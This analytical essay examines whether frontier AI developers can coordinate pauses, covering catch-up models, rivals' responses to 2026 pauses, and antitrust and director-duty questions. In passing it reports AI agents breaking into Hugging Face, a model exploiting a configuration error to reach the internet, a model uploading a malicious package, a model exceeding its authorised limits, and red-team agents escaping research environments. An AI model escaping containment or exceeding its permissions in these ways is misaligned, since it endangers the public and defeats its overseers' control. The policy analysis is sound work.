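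Gan also assumes that a follower gains something important by passing a halted leader. In his model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts at practically everything, in month 39.6. A secret advance therefore benefits the follower only if a government can exploit a temporary lead, for example by using the better AI against its rival before the rival retakes the lead.

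So the dates deserve little weight. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from the growth in computing power and holds in every version Gan tried that had a window at all.

### Companies have less time than states

American developers are much closer to one another than the two states Gan considers. His most similar case is a follower that is six months behind the leader, has equal computing power and copies nothing. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could not start at the original cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

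For rivals with equal computing power, Gan's formula for catch-up time in months is (12/ln 2) × ln[1 + 2^(−d/12) × (1 − 2^(−L/12))], where L is the lead and d is how long the pause has lasted, both in months. A company three months behind would catch a halted leader in about 2.6 months at the start of the pause and 1.3 months a year later. Both times are shorter than the three-month gap because the company has more chips than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

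A pause with a fixed end also limits the leader's exposure, since a rival can secretly gain ground only until the leader resumes. In a six-week pause, a rival three months behind could not overtake the leader even if nobody detected its work, but a rival one month behind could do so in about four weeks. For short pauses between companies, a definite end date may therefore protect a leader better than inspection, provided that the lead is long enough. Growth in computing power barely matters over six weeks, though it roughly halves the window over a year.

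If two companies are level, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats, so cooperation depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a cheater needs to gain 12 months' worth of progress, and can't start if six months' worth is enough. A company that expects customers to switch freely between similar models has less to fear from a rival's short lead than one that expects the rival's AI to start improving itself.

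Gan's payoffs include national survival and military power, so they do not apply to companies. His model also has only two players and no authority above them. But his three conditions do apply to companies, as does the warning that a stable gap in published models can hide a shrinking window.

### What one laboratory can promise

A leader also has to achieve something with the time it gains. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a regulator that promises that a single laboratory's monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of its development will arrive more than 12 months late, about how long a rival would need to catch up.

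Without safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, it would need at least 17.2 months to bring the danger below the ceiling. It has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could both keep the danger below the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months.

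A simple plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety alone, then develops its models as originally planned, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so research that would have needed half of its chips needs only an eighth, and most of the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Growth in chips therefore helps an honest laboratory recover from a pause, even though it also helps a cheat break one. But Gan models the rival only as a deadline and assumes that the laboratory obeys.

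Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition between three American laboratories. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint value would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If one laboratory alone adopts the slow pace, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, and this reduction is only 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

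*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In Gan's model, pausing alone does make the world somewhat safer, but the model has no foreign rivals, and he fitted it so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research.

### Developers outside the arrangement

Foreign rivals limit how much even a perfect domestic agreement could slow capability research. Gan's common rule would leave 0.06% of computing power for this research, and in his two-state model a racing foreign follower would then overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the finish, the leader has to devote at least 0.85% of its computing power to capability research.

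Estimates of how far Chinese developers lag vary with the method. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives about six and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and measures against copying take effect. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. That figure need not contradict the others, because a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

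ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's figure because American companies hold back their best models for longer. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. So if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it.

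Some proposed limits are small by comparison. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait before using new models in research throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about 3.5–5 months, a large part of a seven-month lead.

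A leader may not feel secure even when it has a comfortable lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Gan's framework suggests that a lead is long enough for a particular pause if the rival could not catch up before the leader either noticed the rival's progress and restarted or reached the planned end of the pause. Without a test like this, people can always say that the lead should be longer.

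The number of outsiders is another difficulty. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. American companies could hardly negotiate with each of them, so an arrangement would probably have to involve the Chinese government.

Open-weight models are even harder to include in an agreement, because anyone can download and modify them and their developers can't recall them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. An agreement could prevent its members from releasing more open-weight models, but it couldn't stop outsiders from building on those already released.

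### Whether slowing the leader can raise the total risk

Gan's two-state model gives some support to the objection that a careful leader may make the world more dangerous by slowing down. A ceiling on the monthly risk from the leader's own AI reduces the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the model leaves out the follower. But when the follower is included and races, the ceiling raises the chance that either state causes a catastrophe from 80% to 97%.

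| What the leader does while the follower races | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 99% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all chips serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Limits research to 5% of chips and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
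| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the rule about older models do badly because they slow the leader late, when AI is already very capable. The follower then catches up, so two highly dangerous programmes run at the same time. With an early pause or a steady limit, more of the slowdown happens while models are still fairly weak.

The claim therefore depends on when and how the leader slows down, and on the follower racing whatever happens. In these figures, the follower also learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The left-hand column assumes that the first state to finish can make the other's AI harmless. Without that assumption, nothing the leader does alone helps much, but none of these measures noticeably raises the risk either.

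ChinaTalk's argument about copying only partly answers the concern, because the follower in Gan's model already loses the benefit of the leader's ideas as it catches up, and a lead can become dangerously short without disappearing. Sharing safety research is a better answer. If the danger lasts until both developers finish, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk, but the risk falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

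Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles the rule about older models, which raised the risk to 87%. But two weeks is a very mild version of that rule, and Anthropic's rivals are unlike Gan's reckless follower. His result is therefore a reason to watch the timing of such rules, but not to abandon them.

### What a victim of cheating would really do

A company that catches a rival cheating can resume development, publicise the breach or seek a legal penalty. These threats deter a rival only if it expects someone to carry them out.

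Resuming is the response most fully under the victim's control. With the company payoffs used earlier, a company gets 2 by racing against a cheat and 0 by waiting, so it would resume. But suppose resuming adds a probability x of a disaster that would reduce its payoff by 10. The company would then resume only if 2 − 10x is above 0, which means x must be below 20%. The more dangerous a company thinks racing is, the less credible its threat to resume, which is a problem for any company that paused because of that danger. The company would also have to keep enough staff and chips ready to restart quickly.

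The victim can publicize a secret advance without doing anything dangerous, but it might keep quiet to protect an informant inside the rival, to avoid a lawsuit if the evidence is uncertain, or because the news could prompt every other company to abandon the pause. An embedded evaluator with the right to publish has fewer reasons to keep quiet. But an exploiter that values racing alone at 5 and joint restraint at 4 will accept exposure unless lost customers, staff and goodwill reduce its payoff by more than 1.

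The credibility of a legal penalty depends on a regulator or court, because the victim can't impose one. The law is slow, but a penalty can deter cheating even if it arrives long after the response window has closed. In Gan's game, a government gains 0.7 by cheating successfully instead of cooperating (3.2 rather than 2.5). A penalty of more than 0.7 that was sure to be imposed would leave it worse off than if it had cooperated, even if nobody discovered the cheating in time to respond. An American company could face such a penalty, though the government might hesitate to punish it for giving the country a lead over China. For now, the threat is weaker because, as Gan points out, the developers' White House accord contains no penalties or speed limit.

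## How rivals answered the first moves of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several frontier developers slowed parts of their work or promised to allow inspections. Their rivals' responses are some of the only direct evidence of whether restraint spreads in this industry. The evidence is limited, and most of the slowdowns began as repairs after an accident, not as attempts to persuade anyone.

### Pauses after the summer's accidents

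After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and stopped work on its next Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Axios reported in August that the pause in reinforcement learning for models headed for release lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

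Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This announcement came 13 days after OpenAI announced its own pause, but Anthropic's pause may not have been reciprocation, because it would have had reason to pause even if OpenAI had carried on. Anthropic had accidents of its own to deal with, including one in which its model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python code (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

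OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found several ways out. It fixed these and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

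The timing would have made this pause hard to match. OpenAI had disclosed it by 25 September, the Associated Press reported, so a rival that wanted to pause at the same time had about six days before OpenAI resumed training. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For 22 days after training resumed, twice the length of the pause, rivals relying on public information could have thought that OpenAI was still pausing.

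Reuters relayed a report on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Like the pauses, this showed rivals that OpenAI would accept some delay to fix a serious fault, but gave them much less information about what it would give up when nothing had gone wrong.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

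On 12 September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and called on others to follow. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit them too, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing himself. Anthropic is a large customer of his data centres, which gave him a commercial reason to be friendly.

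Altman told Fortune that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. OpenAI may not have been planning a listing that year anyway, since its finance chief had told employees in August that one could come as early as 2027.

Other leaders offered support without a comparable commitment. Hassabis backed the general direction, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat, but he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

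Altman soon added another practice that he hoped rivals would adopt. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that its precautions are good enough, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities substantially. He limited the offer in a statement that appears in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." In November Amodei made a similar proposal, that the law require risk assessments before new training runs, but there is no sign that he got the idea from OpenAI.

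OpenAI took nine weeks to turn its evaluator pledge into agreements, and the terms were narrower than those Anthropic had given METR. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks neither company delivered the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because protecting intellectual property makes such access expensive and annoying to provide. Providing it looked easy in September but proved harder once the companies had to do it.

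On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei sees the accord as industry-wide support for steps like Anthropic's. It brought in Meta and xAI, which had not promised to admit embedded evaluators. But the companies signed together at a White House event, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would have responded to Anthropic alone.

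### The models that followed

The companies kept releasing models. By early November, The Washington Post had noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced systems despite their calls for a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Also in November, Google added Gemini 4 Neon, for software engineering and long tasks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, according to El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026).

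These releases show that the earlier restraint had a limited effect on what customers could buy. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196* that GPT-6.2 Astra was already out by 26 November, less than two months after the news that OpenAI had shelved version 6.1. If the new model took the place of 6.1, OpenAI may have lost only a month or so of sales from the planned release. The releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because pacing allows development to continue, and a company may have finished much of the training for a November model before it began to slow down.

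### Anthropic's delay and the replies of 30 November

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run came closer to a deliberate first move, because no accident had forced it. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the products Anthropic was already selling. The company mainly risked having a weaker model later.

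It is less clear whether Amodei meant the delay as an invitation to rivals. He said its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, but he also presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as showing that the company believed in the rules he wanted Congress to adopt. Gangwar read the announcement as a request for other companies to do the same. If it was one, Amodei did not say how long a rival should stop, which work it should stop, or what Anthropic would do in return.

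VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that other companies spoke out within hours. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", but neither he nor Hassabis announced a pause.

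Altman and Brockman published the longest reply, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as safety methods and human capabilities improved. Before crossing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show its safeguards were good enough. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

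OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI had published its own models' perplexity history and asked other developers to publish theirs.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in a million, but one splits the sentence into three pieces and the other into six. The geometric average probability per piece is one in 100 for the first model and one in ten for the second, so their perplexities are 100 and 10 even though they predicted the sentence equally well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that comparison is difficult and adds that perplexity misses gains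 from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

Publishing the figures revealed competitively sensitive information, but it was not a response to Anthropic's delay. Mowshowitz was already discussing the figures on 26 November, four days before Amodei announced the delay. OpenAI may have planned its statement for 30 November anyway, because that was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT.

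Altman and Brockman did not offer to delay a run of their own. They cited the September pause, which they said came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", and complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Their complaint fairly describes the trust problem, but the September pause was for repairs after an escape, which makes it weaker evidence of goodwill than a pause without one. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Amodei wanted government agencies with the power to ban dangerous models, while OpenAI did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

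By 3 December, no rival appeared to have matched Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier, so the two companies' best-known pauses did not overlap.

### Whether rivals matched only the cheap steps

| Move | Main cost | What outsiders could check at first | Purpose | Rivals' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, July–August | Weeks of reinforcement learning | Very little | Repair | Anthropic paused risky training by 31 August, after its own accidents |
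| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training, August | Several weeks of some reinforcement learning | Very little | Repair | None known |
| Anthropic's evaluator pledge, 12 September | Disruption and exposed secrets | Whether evaluators arrived and what they published | Invitation | OpenAI promised the same that day and signed narrower agreements nine weeks later |
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September–1 October | 11 days of reinforcement learning and internal use | Very little | Repair | None known |
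| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales of a planned model | Whether the model came out | Repair | None known |
| White House accord, 29 September | Little, as it is voluntary | Who signed | Joint step | Six companies signed together |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures, November | Sensitive information | The figures, but not the calculation | Invitation | None known by 3 December |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced 30 November | At least six weeks, with more than 100 staff moving to other work | The prospectus, but not the original schedule | Own standards, perhaps also an invitation | Statements the same day, but no known delay by 3 December |

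At first sight, rivals matched steps that required little sacrifice and ignored those that required more. OpenAI copied a promise that let it continue developing at full speed, and six companies signed an accord that nobody could enforce. There is no clear case of a company giving up development time because a rival had done so.

But this reading rests on very few cases. Most of the moves that required a sacrifice were repairs, and a company that has not had the same accident may see no reason to copy its rival's repairs. OpenAI's September pause also had only about six days left when the public heard of it. Anthropic's November delay is the only move requiring a sacrifice that could count as an invitation, and three days is too short for a rival to change a training schedule and announce it. Rivals haven't copied every easy step either, since none had clearly published figures like OpenAI's.

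The record is only weak evidence that rivals will match only steps that require little sacrifice, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer starts out 50% sure of this theory. If it is right, the chance of a record like this one might be 90%. If rivals would match a step that required significant sacrifice, given a clear invitation and enough time, the chance might still be 70%, because they have not yet had both. The observer's confidence in the theory should then rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

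Anthropic's delay could provide a better test by the end of January. If a rival postponed a specific run for a similar period without having had an accident of its own, that would be good evidence of reciprocation. If none did, the pessimistic reading would have more support, but the rivals' silence would still be hard to interpret because Amodei did not say what he wanted from them.

### Other reasons for slowing down

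Similar accidents at the two companies best explain the summer pauses. Agents at both companies broke out of tests, and both companies paused reinforcement learning or the testing that had caused trouble. OpenAI also resumed after making repairs, without waiting to see what its rivals would do. A company pausing to persuade others would be more likely to tie the length of its pause to their response.

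Government pressure probably explains the accord but not the pauses. ABC News reported in September that the White House did not want America to lose its lead over China. Trump also pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. By November, the companies may have been thinking about future rules instead. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. A company that expects regulation has a reason to propose rules it can accept, whether or not it cares what its rivals do.

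Share sales could have encouraged either speed or caution. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November, and it could have been disastrous for the offering if someone had stolen its model weights shortly before. But investors were also paying for growth. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining and disclosed the delay before the sale.

Employees may have pushed for caution too. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A company could slow down just to avoid resignations. It would still give up some development time, but rivals would be wrong to expect the same from a company whose staff were less worried.

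### What competition law lets a company do

A company may be reluctant to match a rival's pause because the two might appear to have made a deal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing its own development, and two companies that slow down independently have not made an agreement.

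An agreement to slow down together is much riskier. Holland & Knight explain that courts might treat it as an agreement to limit output. The case can then depend on which legal standard the court applies. If limiting output is the agreement's only purpose, the court can find it illegal per se, without examining its effects. If the restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court will usually apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

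A good safety argument may not protect AI companies under antitrust law. A professional society once argued that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers was needed because price competition would encourage shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could argue that competition to build dangerous models is different, but relying on that argument without help from the government would be a considerable risk.

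How easy an arrangement is to defend also depends on its wording and structure. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is easier to defend, but it lacks the shared timetable that a worried rival would most want.

The Federal Trade Commission can challenge an invitation to collude, including a public one, even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting its only competitor to end a price war. Valassis's chief executive had told analysts on a public call that the company would compete less aggressively if its competitor did too, and would resume the price war if it didn't. Valassis settled the case.

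A statement such as "we will pause for six weeks and continue if you join us" has a similar form but a very different purpose. A company would be safer announcing its own plans and reasons without offering terms, as Anthropic did in November. The law may therefore discourage the clear conditional offers that rivals would find easiest to answer, and encourage vague ones.

Companies are freer to lobby together for laws, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying even if the resulting law would reduce competition. This may be one reason executives who hesitate to negotiate a slowdown with each other are willing to call on Congress to impose one. But a joint halt to training to pressure Congress might not be protected. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers who had jointly refused new cases to make the government of Washington, D.C., raise their pay.

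### Joint research and a possible exemption

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government generally face only single damages, instead of the triple damages that private plaintiffs can normally collect.

Two developers could use this law to run a joint laboratory for testing safeguards. It would help them much less with a pause, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. Holland & Knight therefore describe its protection as partial and suggest that Congress may need to create a new safe harbour, a set of conditions under which companies would not be liable.

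The possibility of triple damages can make an agreement unattractive even to companies that trust each other. With the payoffs used earlier, each company gains 2 more from joint restraint than from joint racing. If each sees a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit, and its share of customers' losses is 4, triple damages would be 12 and the expected loss 2.4. That is more than the gain of 2, so the agreement isn't worth signing. Single damages would reduce the expected loss to 0.8, and full immunity would remove it.

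A safe harbour could let companies agree on common thresholds, fix the dates of a pause and promise to stop if named rivals did. This would make the assurance contracts described earlier much easier to use. But a safe harbour would not force any company to sign one, or show whether those that signed had stopped. An American law also would not protect the companies from European competition authorities.

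Altman and Amodei disagree less about the need for antitrust exemptions than it may seem. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. That is reasonable for safety cases and independent auditors, which do not require competitors to agree on how fast to develop AI. Amodei asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers for coordinated limits on progress, which carry more legal risk.

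The main argument against an exemption is that it could protect the largest companies from competition. If they can agree on how fast their best models will improve, they can spend less on research and charge customers more for older models. They might also choose safety requirements that a smaller competitor could not afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, similarly called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could absorb its fixed costs more easily than companies with many small custom models.

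The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried, according to UA.News. He thinks companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument about AI is public. But some of the lobbying has been private. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its leading lobbyists then promised to revise it. Critics can worry about how Amodei's company would use its influence without thinking he is insincere.

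A narrow exemption could reduce the danger. The government could approve each agreement in advance, publish it and give it an expiry date. Each agreement could cover only very large training runs, allow new developers to join on equal terms, and exclude any terms on prices or customers. This would leave smaller companies free to compete, though safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

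Companies could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would be quicker to get than a new law, but it would not stop a customer from suing.

### Directors and investors

Holland & Knight also list directors' duties to the company and its shareholders among the risks of a pacing arrangement. But American courts generally defer to business decisions that directors make in good faith and with proper information. A board that slowed training to protect valuable model weights would usually have a good defence, and a better one if it had explained the risk to investors in advance.

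Without going to court, investors can still put pressure on a board by selling their shares or, if they have enough votes, replacing the directors. How much this matters varies between companies. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders could neither stop him from slowing development nor force him to slow it.

Courts give directors much less protection if they knowingly approve something illegal. Because a joint slowdown might violate the Sherman Act, it is riskier for directors than a slowdown their company chooses alone, even if the joint one would better protect the company from disaster without putting it further behind its rivals.
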